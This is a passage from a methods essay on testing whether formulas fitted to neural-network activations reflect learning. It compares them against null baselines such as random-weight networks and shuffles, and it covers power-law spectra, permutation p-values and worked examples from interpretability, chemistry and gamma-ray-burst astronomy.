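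Two common components counteract this. Layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activations to a fixed mean and variance, removed the effect of weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low for every activation function. Transformers normally have both, and Teney and colleagues found that transformers with random weights produce low-complexity sequences. They also built a network from sine waves in which all frequencies were equally likely. Its random functions looked like white noise, so simplicity is not a property of neural networks in general.

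Researchers have reported a strong correlation between an architecture's complexity at initialization and its complexity after training. When a simple formula fits a trained network, the fit may therefore be partly due to the architecture.

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) proved a related bias for very wide networks in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*. They studied random ReLU networks that sort strings of n bits into two classes, and asked how many bits must be flipped to change the class. The nearest string in the other class is on average at least √(n / (2π ln n)) bits away, or about 5 bits when n is 1,000. If the bits are flipped at random, the average number of flips needed grows in proportion to n, and was about n/3 in simulations with two hidden layers. For a classifier drawn uniformly from all possible ones, the nearest string in the other class is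 on average one bit away, and random flipping takes two flips on average.

This is because one bit has little influence on a wide random network. Flipping it changes the output by a random amount with variance at most 4Q/n, where Q is the average squared output. After h flips, the variance is about 4hQ/n, so it is comparable to Q only when h is near n/4. With tanh, the averages grow with n in the same way, but for some weight scales the factor in front shrinks exponentially with the number of layers.

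"Simple" here means insensitive to small changes in the input. A short formula may not be simple in this sense. For example, the product x₁x₂…xₙ of bits valued +1 and −1 changes sign when any single bit flips, and random networks almost never compute it. A smooth function of 1,000 inputs is simple in this sense but may have no short formula. Null baselines will tend to be highest for smooth formulas with few inputs.

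### A power law in every layer

The inputs matter as much as the architecture, and the variance spectrum of activations is a good example. Record a layer's activations on many inputs and apply principal component analysis. Let λⱼ be the variance along the j-th component, in descending order. A power law says that

λⱼ ≈ c · j^(−α)

which is a straight line of slope −α when both axes are logarithmic. Theories of how a network's error falls with size and data often assume such a spectrum, so finding one in a trained network could look like an important discovery.

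Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, computed this spectrum for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and for the layers of an MLP with four hidden layers, a convolutional network (CNN) and a residual network (ResNet-20). They fitted a line to log λⱼ against log j for ranks 11 to 200, leaving out the first ten ranks because in trained networks those mainly reflect the averages of the ten image classes.

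The images themselves have a slope of −1.35, with an R² of 0.999. Every layer of every network, random or trained, had an R² of at least 0.977. The slopes differed much more:

| Network | Random weights | Trained, flattest layer | Trained, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP with ReLU | −0.95 after four layers | −0.89 | −1.53 |
| CNN | −1.05 to −1.39, ending at −1.05 | −0.56 | −1.46 |
| ResNet-20 | −1.13 to −1.34 | −0.33 | −1.40 |

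Each random MLP layer made the spectrum flatter. After four layers, the slope was −1.07 with tanh instead of ReLU. Adding layer normalization to the ReLU network flattened its slope to −0.70. The spectrum in ResNet-20 stayed closer to that of the images, probably because residual connections carry the input forward.

Paquette and colleagues rescaled every layer of these MLPs so that the sums entering tanh had a mean square of 1. With PyTorch's default initialization, which they did not use, the typical size of these sums was 0.29 in the first layer and only 0.055 in the fourth. Sums this small leave the network almost linear, so studying it would reveal little about how a nonlinear layer affects the spectrum.

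### Why the power law survives random weights

A layer first multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then applies a nonlinear function. Neither step destroys the power law.

Let H be the covariance matrix of the inputs, with eigenvalues proportional to j^(−α), and let W be a random matrix that produces d outputs. The output covariance WᵀHW/d has the same nonzero eigenvalues as √H (WWᵀ/d) √H. When d is large, WWᵀ/d is close to the identity matrix on the leading directions of the input, because each of its entries averages over d independent random numbers. The leading output eigenvalues therefore stay within a constant factor of the input eigenvalues. Paquette and colleagues prove this for roughly the first d/log d eigenvalues, and show that the remaining input directions contribute too little to change the pattern.

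The nonlinear step creates products of inputs. For instance, squaring a weighted sum gives terms such as x₁x₂, whose variance is the product of two eigenvalues and so is proportional to (ab)^(−α) for ranks a and b. Sorting these products by size gives the new spectrum. There are 236 pairs of different ranks whose product is at most 100, and 3,519 pairs whose product is at most 1,000. So when the variance falls by a factor of 10^α, the rank rises about 15-fold instead of 10-fold. On a log-log plot, a line between these two points has a slope of −0.85α, a little flatter than the original −α.

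In general, for an activation function that is a polynomial of degree p, the theorem gives

λⱼ ∝ (log^(p−1)(j + 1) / j)^α

The exponent α is exactly the same as the input's. The logarithm changes slowly, but its effect is visible over ranks 11 to 200. For an input with α = 1.31, the fitted slopes for three polynomial activation functions were between −1.06 and −1.17.

The proof covers one layer with normally distributed inputs and weights, a polynomial activation function and α above 1. It does not cover ReLU or tanh, for which the evidence comes from experiments. The condition on α matters because a random layer can break a power law when the input spectrum is flat enough. In simulations with α of 0.5 and the activation function y³, the spectrum had a step instead of following one line.

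### Comparing constants instead of fit

An R² of 0.98 for the power law is not evidence of learning if the power law fits random layers equally well. The slope may still be evidence, because between ranks 11 and 200 the variance falls by a factor of about 16 in the last layer of the random ReLU network and by about 85 in that of the trained one.

A researcher can restate the claim accordingly. "The last layer's variances follow a power law" becomes "over ranks 11 to 200, training changed the last layer's slope from −0.95 to −1.53". Random networks could refute the second claim, since their slopes might have turned out to be just as steep. To test a claim of this kind:

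1. Fix the form of the formula and the range of the data. Paquette and colleagues warn that slopes depend on the fit window, so only slopes from the same window are comparable.
2. Fit the constants separately in each trained and each null network. If a new search chose a new form for each network, the constants would have no common meaning.
3. Check that the form fits both groups acceptably. A slope describes a curved line poorly.
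4. Compare the difference between the groups with the variation among random seeds.

The standard error from a regression program can't replace that variation, because it assumes the 190 points are independent. They are sorted variances from a single network, so neighbouring points deviate from the line together.

Constants can also compensate for each other. In c·(j + b)^(−α), a larger b with a larger α gives nearly the same curve over a limited range, so two networks may have different constants but almost identical spectra. It is safer to compare the fitted curves, or to fix b at the same value for all the networks.

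An exponent can also change without training. Random ReLU and tanh layers flattened the slope by up to 0.26 per layer, so a trained network's slope should be compared with the random network's, not with the images' −1.35. The result also depends on the layer. In ResNet-20, the trained last layer's slope of −1.40 is only slightly steeper than the random network's steepest, −1.34, while the flattest trained layer, at −0.33, is far outside the random range.

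The two MLPs in the table differ in set-up as well as training. The trained one started from PyTorch's default initialization and had offsets, while the random one had rescaled layers and no offsets. These differences hardly matter for ReLU, because the slopes of random networks built in the two ways agree within 0.03. A tanh comparison would need both networks to have the same set-up.

### Power law or truncated power law

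A high R² on logarithmic axes is weak evidence for a power law, because sorted values can only fall and logarithmic axes make many falling curves look nearly straight. By rank 200, the curve e^(−j/100)/j has fallen to less than a sixth of the 1/j power law that matches it at rank 11, yet a straight line fits the curve between those ranks with an R² of 0.98. A straight-line fit to e^(−√j), which contains no power law, has an R² of 0.97.

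The first of these curves is a truncated power law, a power law multiplied by an exponential cut-off. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, tested whether this form describes trained weights better than the pure one. Earlier work had fitted power laws to the largest eigenvalues of WᵀW, where W is a trained weight matrix. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow examined eight such spectra from image classifiers, with three checks:

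- They calculated the local slope along the curve, which should be constant for a power law.
- They fitted a power law to each spectrum and to 2,500 synthetic datasets that really followed one, then compared the quality of the fits. This gives a p-value that allows for the fitted exponent.
- They used a likelihood ratio to compare the power law with the truncated one.

Six of the eight spectra failed, five of them with p-values below 0.002. The sixth, from VGG19, had a p-value of 0.059, but the truncated form fitted it significantly better. Thamm and colleagues note that the lack of a power law in one of their networks was not immediately evident on a log-log plot. They conclude that the fitted exponent is a heuristic for describing spectra, not a property of the tail.

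The same caution applies to activations. The slope over ranks 11 to 200 is useful for comparing networks even if the true curve bends, as it does slightly in random layers according to the theorem above. But to claim that the curve follows a power law, a researcher would have to show that a pure power law fits better than a truncated or logarithmically corrected one.

### Power laws found only after training

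Other studies have reported power laws that random networks do not follow. One describes the number of Rosetta neurons, and two others describe quantities inside a single network.

In *Scale-invariant representation of machine learning*, Lee and Jo (2022) applied a threshold to every neuron to turn each layer's activations into a binary code, then counted how many images shared each code. In trained networks with progressively narrower layers, the number of codes shared by exactly k images fell roughly as a power of k, with a few codes covering many images. Before training, the first layer sometimes showed this pattern, depending on the initialization, while the deeper layers assigned nearly all images to a few codes. The pattern began to appear after one pass through the training data.

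The initialization may explain much of this difference. Lee and Jo say that repeated random transformations average out the signal, so the activations of deep layers barely vary between images. A threshold then gives almost every image the same code. Repeating the test with random weights scaled to preserve the signal, or with a separate threshold at each neuron's median, would help test this explanation. So far, the result shows that these particular random networks lack the pattern, but it doesn't show that only training can produce it. Another limitation is that the evidence for the power laws consists of log-log plots judged by eye.

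In *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022), Xie, Tang and colleagues studied the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions. They fitted a power law to the 1,000 largest eigenvalues and calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions. The power law is rejected at the 5% level if the distance exceeds 0.043.

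| Image dataset | Untrained LeNet | Trained LeNet |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.080 | 0.009 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.097 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.066 | 0.028 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.094 | 0.032 |

This test is much stricter than R². If the 1,000 eigenvalues followed e^(−j/1000)/j exactly, the distance would be about 0.056 and the test would reject the power law, although R² on logarithmic axes would be 0.99. The Hessian spectrum of a random network can therefore fail the power-law test and still look quite straight on those axes. Paquette and colleagues did not apply a distance test to their activations, and some of their layers might fail one.

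However, the test cannot explain the gap between trained and untrained networks, because Xie and colleagues applied it to both. The fit improved with training, by a factor of about nine on MNIST. The critical value of 0.043 is also too lenient, because it assumes that the power law's exponent was fixed in advance. This makes the rejections of the power law for untrained networks more convincing and the acceptances for trained networks less convincing.

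Whether a random network already follows a power law probably depends mostly on which quantity is measured. The covariance of a layer's activations depends only on the inputs and the weights below it, so a random layer can preserve the input's power law. The Hessian also depends on the labels and on the network's errors, and training changes both the weights and the errors. But training did not always give the Hessian a power law. The distance rose from 0.013 to 0.278 when the number of images per training step went from 640 to 768, and it was 0.180 when 40% of the labels were wrong. Very small networks did not follow the power law either. The Hessian's power law therefore seems to accompany successful training of a sufficiently large network. The tables list only one untrained LeNet per dataset, so they do not show how much the result depends on the initialization.

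### Three verdicts on a formula

A comparison with null networks can support three different conclusions, and a formula that fails to beat its baseline is not necessarily wrong.

A formula is **false** if it does not describe the trained network, either because it fails on held-out data or because another formula of similar complexity fits clearly better. The pure power law is false for six of the eight weight spectra.

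A formula that describes trained and random networks about equally well reflects the architecture or the data. An approximate power law in activation variances is one example. Such a formula is correct and can be useful for prediction, but it doesn't show what the network learned.

A formula is **learned** if it fits trained networks better than suitable null networks, or if its constants differ between trained and null networks by more than they vary among seeds. The steep slope in the last layer of the trained MLP is an example.

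A researcher can separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data by keeping the random network and changing its inputs. Paquette and colleagues replaced the CIFAR-10 images with normally distributed noise that had the same covariance. After a random ReLU layer, the spectra for the images and the noise agreed within a few percent, so the spectrum depends on the covariance of the images and hardly at all on what they show. The next step would be to use noise with equal variance in every direction. Such noise has no power law for the layer to pass on, so any power law in the output would have to come from the architecture.

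Tests against chance can give different results for a formula's form and its constants, as they do for the activation spectrum. Training can also produce departures from randomness even when the proposed formula is false. Before training, the weight spectra that Thamm and colleagues studied follow the Marchenko–Pastur law for random matrices. After training, they have a few much larger eigenvalues, and the associated directions no longer look random, but a power law is usually the wrong description of this change.

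The second verdict also does not explain how the trained network comes to obey the formula. Random MLP layers made the spectrum flatter than that of the images, while the last layer of the trained MLP had a steeper one. The trained network therefore cannot get its power law only by passing on the input's spectrum.

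## Running the search on the baselines and comparing the results

A null baseline gives a fair comparison only if the null data go through everything that the real data went through. This includes the equation search and every choice that the researcher made by looking at the data, such as which neuron to report. The same procedure works for shuffles, synthetic noise and null networks:

1. Write down the claim, the null baseline that could refute it, and the fit statistic.
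2. List every choice in the analysis that depends on the data, and turn each one into a rule that a program can follow.
3. Run the complete analysis on the real data and save the whole accuracy-complexity front for every target.
4. Generate B null datasets.
5. Run the same analysis on each of them, with the same search budget and a new random seed.
6. Count the null runs that do at least as well as the real one, and calculate the p-value and the increment over the baseline.
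7. As a separate test, refit the constants of the formula found in the real data to each null dataset.

### Fixing the fit statistic

The fit statistic has to reduce a whole run to one number. For a search over many neurons, it could be the highest held-out R² that any neuron reaches with a formula of complexity 9 or less. (A front often has no formula at exactly complexity 9.)

Many statistics would work for this comparison. *Testing for no effect in regression problems* (Ciszewski, Söhl and colleagues, 2023) describes a permutation test for any class of regression models, from straight lines to neural networks. The paper uses R² because it is easy to interpret, but shows that the test also works with other measures of fit.

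The researcher has to choose one measure of fit before seeing the results. Comparing the real and null runs on five unrelated measures and reporting the one with the lowest p-value raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to 23%. Measures of fit are usually correlated, so the true chance would be lower, but it would be hard to say by how much.

### Repeating every choice

The table lists common choices and what each null run needs in order to match them.

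| Choice made on the real data | What to do in every null run |
|---|---|
| The best-fitting neuron out of 500 | Search 500 neurons and keep the best |
| The layer where formulas fit best | Search every layer that was a candidate |
| A direction found by principal component analysis | Recompute the components on the null activations |
| Input variables kept after a first search | Repeat the first search and the elimination |
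| Operators added because early fits were poor | Add them by the same rule |
| A formula picked from the front | Apply the same selection rule |

Skipping one of these steps can change the baseline substantially. With 200 data points, the best of a million independent expressions typically fits a single neuron with an R² of about 0.11 by chance. The best fit across 500 unrelated neurons would reach about 0.17. A researcher who reports the best of 500 neurons but shuffles only that one would therefore compare its R² with 0.11 instead of 0.17.

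Even a researcher who chose a neuron in the trained network without a search needs a rule for choosing one in each null network, because neuron 37 of a trained network has no counterpart in a random one. If the researcher picked neuron 37 because it responded most strongly to numbers, the fair choice in each null network is the neuron that responds most strongly to numbers.

Researchers in other fields already repeat their whole analysis in this way. *Condition-Specific LC Retention Time Prediction* predicts how long chemical compounds take to pass through a chromatography column. The study shuffled these times among 105 compounds and, for each of 100 shuffles, filtered and selected variables, tuned the model and fitted it again. *Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity using motion-corrected QSM MRI* (2026) shuffled severity scores among patients 200 times and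 used the shuffled scores for both tuning and fitting. It kept patients in the same cross-validation groups throughout, so the real and null runs differed only in which score was paired with each patient.

Ciszewski and colleagues refit the model to every shuffle but do not retune its settings. This is fair if the researcher chose the settings without using the real pairing. If they adjusted the operators and penalties to improve the fit to the real data, the comparison is biased against the null runs.

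Some choices, such as rejecting a formula because it looks implausible, are hard to turn into a rule. To test these, a colleague can mix the real front with 19 null fronts, remove the labels and ask the researcher to pick the most convincing one. If there is nothing to find, the researcher has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real front. This works only if the researcher has not yet seen the real front. Otherwise, the researcher needs to test the chosen formula on new data.

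### Matching the search budget

Every null run needs the same operators, complexity limit, sample size, number of iterations and number of restarts as the real run. A shorter search tends to find worse formulas, so giving the null runs fewer iterations or restarts makes the real fit look better by comparison.

The real search can accidentally get a larger budget than the null runs. A researcher who sees a promising front may leave the search running overnight, or try five more random seeds and keep the best result. The null runs then need the same extra time or seeds. Measuring the budget in expressions evaluated is safer than measuring it in hours, because a busy computer evaluates fewer expressions per hour.

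The scale of the target can also cause a mismatch. Suppose the search program adds a fixed penalty for each unit of complexity to the squared error. If a null network's activations are ten times smaller than the trained network's, the squared errors are 100 times smaller, and the same penalty counts 100 times as much. The null search will then return shorter, less accurate formulas. Rescaling every target to a variance of 1 before the search prevents this.

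#### When the full search is too expensive

If the real search takes ten hours, 100 null runs take 1,000 hours. The researcher can instead run a half-hour search, with fewer iterations or a lower complexity limit, on the real data and all 100 null datasets, which takes about 50 hours. The p-value has to come from comparing the shorter search's result on the real data with its results on the null datasets. The researcher can still report the formula from the ten-hour search, but should not compare its R² with those from the null runs. If the shorter search does badly on the real data, the test is less likely to detect a real relation, but it does not produce more false positives.

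Researchers can also save time by stopping early when the result is clear. If they planned 99 null runs and five have already matched the real fit, the final p-value will be at least 0.06, so the result cannot be significant at the 5% level. They should not keep adding null runs until the p-value falls below 0.05, because this increases the rate of false positives.

### Rerunning the search and refitting the formula

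A researcher can compare a formula with null data in two ways:

- **Rerunning the search** shows how well the best formula for the null data fits. If the real fit is better, the data contain a relation that the search would not find by chance.
- **Refitting the formula** keeps the form found in the real data and adjusts only its constants to the null data. If the real fit is better, this particular form describes the real data better than the null data.

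Refitting the formula to shuffled data is much faster than repeating the search, but the test is far too easy to pass if the formula came from a search. Suppose there is no relation between the inputs and the target, and a search over a million expressions finds a formula with an R² of 0.11 on 200 points. If the researcher shuffles the target and refits only the formula's scale and offset, the average R² is 0.005, and about one shuffle in a million would reach 0.11. The formula would seem highly significant only because the search picked it to fit the unshuffled noise. The refitting test is valid on data that the search didn't use.

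Studies of drug molecules show both approaches. Chemists predict a compound's activity from a few numerical descriptors chosen from a large pool, and they call the shuffle baseline "y-randomization". *QSAR and molecular docking for the search of AOX inhibitors* had 331 descriptors for only 34 compounds, and repeated the descriptor selection on each of 100 shuffles. *QSAR Classification Models for Predicting the Activity of Inhibitors of Beta-Secretase (BACE1)* kept the final model's descriptors and refitted the model to shuffled activities. It also tested randomly chosen descriptors on the real activities. These two tests can show that the chosen descriptors do better than random ones and that the model loses its accuracy when the activities are shuffled. To rule out a chance fit, the researcher also needs to know how well descriptors selected for the shuffled activities would do, which neither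 test measures.

*y-Randomization and its variants in QSPR/QSAR* (2007) compared several baselines that repeat the descriptor selection. Shuffling the activities gave a lower chance R² than replacing the descriptors with random numbers, because real descriptors are correlated and so offer fewer independent ways to fit the data. The study recommends comparing a model's R² with both chance values whenever possible. Some published equations failed this test.

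Readers can also use the random-number version to judge a paper whose data are not public, because it requires only the number of data points, the size of the pool and the number of variables in the final model. For an equation search, they would also need the operators and the search settings. Since this version tends to overstate the chance level, passing it is good evidence that a result beats chance, but a model may fail only because the real variables were correlated.

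#### Both tests on null networks

Rerunning and refitting support different claims about training. The table shows how to interpret each combination.

| Search rerun on null networks | Formula refitted to null networks | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Fits worse | Fits worse | The trained network follows a short formula and the random ones do not |
| Fits as well | Fits worse | Random networks follow short formulas too, but different ones |
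| Fits as well | Fits as well | The relation probably comes from the architecture or the inputs |
| Fits worse | Fits as well | The null searches missed a formula within their reach |

The last row also checks whether the search was thorough. The formula from the trained network uses the same operators and stays within the allowed complexity, so a thorough null search should find it or something better. If refitting that formula gives a better fit to the search data than rerunning the search does, the search was too short.

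For the refitting test, the researcher has to refit the formula to every candidate neuron in the null network and keep the best fit. Even then, the comparison favours the trained network, because the search chose the formula's form to suit that network. A researcher with several trained networks can avoid this problem by finding the formula in one, then refitting it to the others and to the null networks, none of which were used in the search.

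### The p-value

If b of the B null runs fit at least as well as the real run, then

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

The 1 stands for the real run. If the null hypothesis is true, the real result is one more draw from the same distribution as the null results, so it is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 results. It has a 1/(B + 1) chance of ranking first and a 3/(B + 1) chance of ranking in the top three.

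Some researchers use b/B instead, treating the null runs as a sample from which to estimate the true p-value. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this produces too many false positives at the usual thresholds, even though b/B is an unbiased estimate. If a researcher rejects the null hypothesis whenever b/B is at most α, the actual false positive rate is

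(⌊Bα⌋ + 1) / (B + 1)

where ⌊Bα⌋ is Bα rounded down. With 20 null runs and α = 0.05, this is 2/21, or 9.5%, almost twice the intended rate.

The error is worse with many targets. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 of them will have b = 0 and therefore an apparent p-value of zero. No correction for multiple testing can remove them, because zero multiplied by any number is zero. With 500 neurons and 100 shuffles each, about five neurons would get an apparent p-value of zero by chance alone.

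*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula with the added 1 is exact when the shuffles all differ from one another and from the real order. Researchers normally draw shuffles without checking for repeats, which makes the p-value slightly too high. The difference is negligible when shuffling thousands of tokens, but it can matter when there are only a few documents to rearrange.

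With B null runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 runs, 0.0099 for 100 and 0.005 for the 200 shuffles in the Parkinson's study. A real fit that narrowly beats all 100 null runs therefore has the same p-value as one that beats them by a wide margin. A paper with p = 0.001 does not necessarily have stronger evidence than one with p = 0.0099, since it may just have used more null runs.

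For null networks, a small p-value means the trained network is unlikely to be another draw from the chosen distribution of random networks. It could differ from them because of what it learned or because of something simpler, such as the scale of its weights.

### Several complexity levels or targets

The accuracy-complexity front gives a separate comparison at every complexity, but the researcher must not choose the most favourable level afterwards and report its p-value. With 20 independent levels, chance alone would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 in 64% of studies. Results at neighbouring levels are usually similar, so the actual rate is lower but still above 5%.

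Fixing one complexity in advance avoids the problem. Otherwise, the researcher can use the largest advantage at any level as the fit statistic:

1. At each complexity c, calculate the mean m_c and standard deviation s_c of R² over all B + 1 runs, including the real one.
2. Convert every run's R² to z_c = (R²_c − m_c) / s_c.
3. For each run, take the largest z_c over all levels.
4. Calculate the p-value by comparing the real run's maximum with the null runs' maxima.

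R² on the search data tends to rise with complexity, so without the conversion in step 2 the maximum would nearly always come from the longest formulas. The mean and standard deviation include the real run so that all runs are treated alike, which keeps the p-value valid.

Taking the maximum also corrects for searching many targets. Suppose a researcher searches 500 neurons in the real data and in each of 99 shuffles, and records the highest R² from each shuffle. If the largest of these 99 values is 0.17, every neuron with an R² above 0.17 in the real data has a corrected p-value of 0.01. The usual alternative, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 500 neurons, it would require a p-value of 0.0001 or lower for each neuron, and therefore at least 9,999 shuffles.

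A few neurons with rare, very large activations may have a much higher chance level than the rest and determine the maximum on their own. With shuffles, the researcher can prevent this by converting R² to z separately for each neuron. This is not possible with null networks, because their neurons don't correspond to those in the network being studied.

#### Limiting the share of false discoveries

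The maximum protects against even one false claim, which is stricter than necessary for a study that reports many formulas. Such a study can instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false results among those it reports. If the formulas for 100 real neurons exceed some R², and an average of five per null run exceed it, about 5% of the 100 formulas are probably false.

Lassen, Thomson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations*, took this approach to study which weather conditions predict the Northern Annular Mode, an index of circulation around the Arctic, over the following days. They had 7,875 candidate variables and 772 starting dates from 46 winters. For each variable, they tried every threshold that divided the dates into two large enough groups and kept the one that explained the most variance.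 A relationship also had to pass a stability test, in which they chose the threshold using 70% of the winters and checked the direction of the effect in the rest. The direction had to agree in at least 95% of 1,000 random divisions of the winters.

They then repeated the whole procedure, including the 1,000 divisions, on 100 shuffled datasets. Each shuffle moved complete ten-day trajectories of the index to dates in other winters, which preserved the correlation between successive days. In the real data, 283 single-variable relationships survived.

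Repeating the stability test matters because Lassen and colleagues chose the candidate variables using all the winters, including those they later held out. A chance relationship that looks strong in the full data is therefore likely to pass. The null runs selected variables the same way, so they show how often this happens. Searching for one threshold takes much less computation than searching for an equation, so Lassen and colleagues could run this many repetitions.

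### Reporting the increment

The p-value depends only on how the real fit ranks among the null runs, so a paper should also report how much better the real fit is. The simplest measure is the real R² minus the median R² of the null runs at the same complexity, reported with the range of the null results.

An example from Ciszewski and colleagues shows why both numbers are necessary. They generated ten data points from y = x₁² + x₂² plus a little noise and fitted a three-layer neural network to them. Only two of 200 shuffles gave a higher R² than the real data, for a p-value of 0.015. But the network was so flexible that it could also fit some of the shuffled data very well. They also drew ten other samples of the same size, and in five of them at least one of 200 shuffles gave a higher R² than the real data. They advise caution when shuffled data give an R² close to the real one, even if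 the test rejects the null hypothesis.

They calculated R² on the data they used for fitting. On held-out data, the null R² should be near zero or negative, and the increment is easier to interpret. If the null median is negative, it is better to report it alongside the increment, because an R² of 0.05 over a median of −0.30 gives an increment of 0.35 for a formula that predicts almost nothing.

The increment matters especially when there are few null runs. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), an interpretability study, uses permutation tests throughout. Where only a few distinct rearrangements are possible, it sets a minimum effect size in advance and treats the p-value as supporting evidence. Someone with only 19 null networks could do the same, for example by requiring an increment of at least 0.2.

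### An invented example

In this made-up example, a researcher searches 500 neurons in one layer of a trained network for formulas that predict activations from four properties of the input. The researcher decides beforehand to use the highest held-out R² of any neuron at complexity 9 as the fit statistic. The researcher then repeats the search over all 500 neurons on 99 shuffles that move whole documents, and on 19 networks with new random weights.

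| Data | Median R² | Highest R² | Runs that reach 0.81 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.81 | 0.81 | – | – |
| 99 shuffles | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0 | 1/100 = 0.01 |
| 19 null networks | 0.66 | 0.86 | 2 | 3/20 = 0.15 |

The association between the inputs and the activation is real, since no shuffle came close to 0.81. But the result does not show that the network learned it, because in two of the 19 random networks, a formula of the same complexity fitted a neuron at least as well. The increment is 0.77 over the shuffles but only 0.15 over the random networks. A paper that reported only the shuffles could correctly give p = 0.01 and still mislead readers into thinking the result showed learning.

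A p-value of 0.15 also does not show that training contributed nothing. Using 99 null networks instead of 19 would make the p-value more precise, but it would still be near 0.11 if about one in ten of those networks reached 0.81.

Refitting could support a narrower claim. Suppose the researcher refits the formula to all 500 neurons in each null network, and R² never exceeds 0.5. In a second trained network that was not used in the search, the formula reaches an R² of 0.78. The second network ranks first among the 20 networks compared, so p = 0.05. This suggests that training produces this particular formula, even though random networks have neurons that follow other formulas just as closely.

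### A gamma-ray-burst study

*Ranking Prompt-Plateau Correlations in Gamma-Ray Bursts with Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports an equation search with a shuffle baseline. Gamma-ray bursts are brief, extremely bright explosions in distant galaxies. In many of them, the X-ray afterglow stays nearly constant in brightness for minutes or hours before fading, a phase called the plateau. The study looked for a formula that predicts the plateau's luminosity, L_a.

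The data covered 251 bursts and 13 candidate variables. The researchers considered every subset of one, two or three variables, 377 in all. They ran a short PySR search on each subset, then a deeper search on the subsets that did best. They fitted formulas to 75% of the bursts and ranked them by their mean absolute error on the remaining 25%. The top formulas all had nearly the same form, such as

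log L_a ≈ 0.859 (log L_peak − log T_a)

where L_peak is the peak luminosity of the initial burst and T_a is the duration of the plateau. This formula has a mean error of 0.367 on the held-out bursts and an R² of 0.87. The logarithms are to base 10, so a typical prediction is wrong by a factor of about 2.3.

For the null baseline, the researchers shuffled log L_a among the bursts 100 times and ran a new search each time. The null formulas had a mean error of about 0.9, or a factor of about 8. None did as well as the real formula, so p = 1/101, or about 0.0099.

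#### A smaller search on the null data

The null runs repeated only part of the analysis. They used a fast search over the five subsets of variables that had ranked highest on the real data, while the real formula came from 377 subsets and a deeper search. The five subsets were also nearly identical. All contained L_peak and T_a, and four had one more variable each.

This difference in search size probably does not change the conclusion. Going from five subsets to 377 multiplies the number of candidates by 75. With about 63 held-out bursts, the chance-level estimate suggests that this would add at most about 0.14 to the R² of the null runs, leaving them far below 0.87. The association is therefore very unlikely to be a chance fit, but the p-value of 0.0099 applies to the restricted search and not to the ranking of all 377 subsets. The study describes the null test as restricted.

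#### The reused validation set

The researchers used the same held-out bursts to screen the subsets, rank the formulas and report the final errors. They acknowledge that the errors are useful for ranking but are biased estimates of accuracy on new bursts.

The null results show the effect of this reuse. The study's figures imply that log L_a has a standard deviation of about 1.28, while the null formulas had a root mean square error of about 1.21. This gives an R² of roughly 0.1 on held-out data with no relation in it, where an unbiased test should give zero or less. The likely reason is that the null runs also chose their best formulas by the held-out error.

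The researchers also compared the selected form with an older one-variable formula over 100 new random divisions of the data. The selected form had a lower error in all 100, so its advantage does not depend on one lucky division. But they did not repeat the search, and every new test set included bursts that had helped to select the formula.

Better evidence against a chance fit comes from a formula with the same two variables that astronomers had already proposed. The study kept its published slopes, adjusted only the offset, and got an R² of about 0.80 on the held-out bursts. A formula with one fitted constant can fit very little noise. However, the earlier work may have used some of the same bursts.

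#### The shared distance factor

Astronomers cannot measure luminosity directly, so they calculate it by multiplying the observed brightness by the square of the distance. L_a and L_peak therefore contain the same distance factor. Like any factor shared by both sides of a formula, it can make a relation beat the shuffle baseline even if the two luminosities have no physical link.

The researchers therefore fitted both luminosities as linear functions of the logarithm of distance and subtracted the predictions. They then refitted the formula to what remained, with separate slopes for L_peak and T_a. For the 246 bursts with complete data, R² fell from 0.82 to 0.62, while the typical error rose only slightly, from 0.535 to 0.569. R² fell mainly because distance accounts for nearly half of the variance in L_a, so removing it left less variance to explain. The remaining relation is substantial,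 but the researchers warn that the correction is approximate and does not allow for faint bursts that telescopes miss.

The researchers also repeated the null comparison with a correction for distance, but they shuffled the luminosities before removing the distance factor, which makes the test too easy to pass. A shuffled luminosity no longer depends on the burst's distance, so there was almost nothing to remove, and the null error stayed at about 1.19. In the real data, the correction reduces the standard deviation of log L_a to about 0.93, so guessing the average corrected luminosity for every burst would have had a smaller error than the typical null run.

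A matched test would remove the distance factor first, then shuffle the corrected luminosities, search all 377 subsets and search the best ones more deeply. With 100 shuffles, there would be 37,700 short searches. If each took one minute on one processor core, they would take about ten hours on a 64-core machine, plus the time for the deeper searches. With 20 shuffles, the short searches would take about two hours, and the smallest possible p-value would be 0.048. Twenty shuffles would be enough here because the gap between the real and null errors is so large.

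## Published cases and what beating the baselines shows

Dravid and colleagues tested their power law for Rosetta neurons against two baselines, untrained networks and permuted activations. Together, these baselines show where the matches between models come from, but they are a much weaker test of the power law itself.

### How Rosetta neurons are counted

The count starts from two models that different groups trained separately:

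1. Run the same inputs through both models. For language models, these were about 10 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text.
2. Line up the activations. The two models split text into tokens differently, so Dravid and colleagues cut the text only where both have a token boundary, and average each neuron's activations within each piece.
3. Calculate the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other.
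4. Count a pair as a match if each neuron is the other's most highly correlated counterpart.

The study paired language models of similar size from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5), with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, and image models with 80 million to 5 billion. The number of matching neurons, called Rosetta neurons, grew as c·x^α, where x is the average number of neurons in the two models. The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7, with an R² of around 0.99. Doubling the number of neurons therefore raises the number of matches by about 41% to 62%, so Rosetta neurons make up a smaller share of larger networks.

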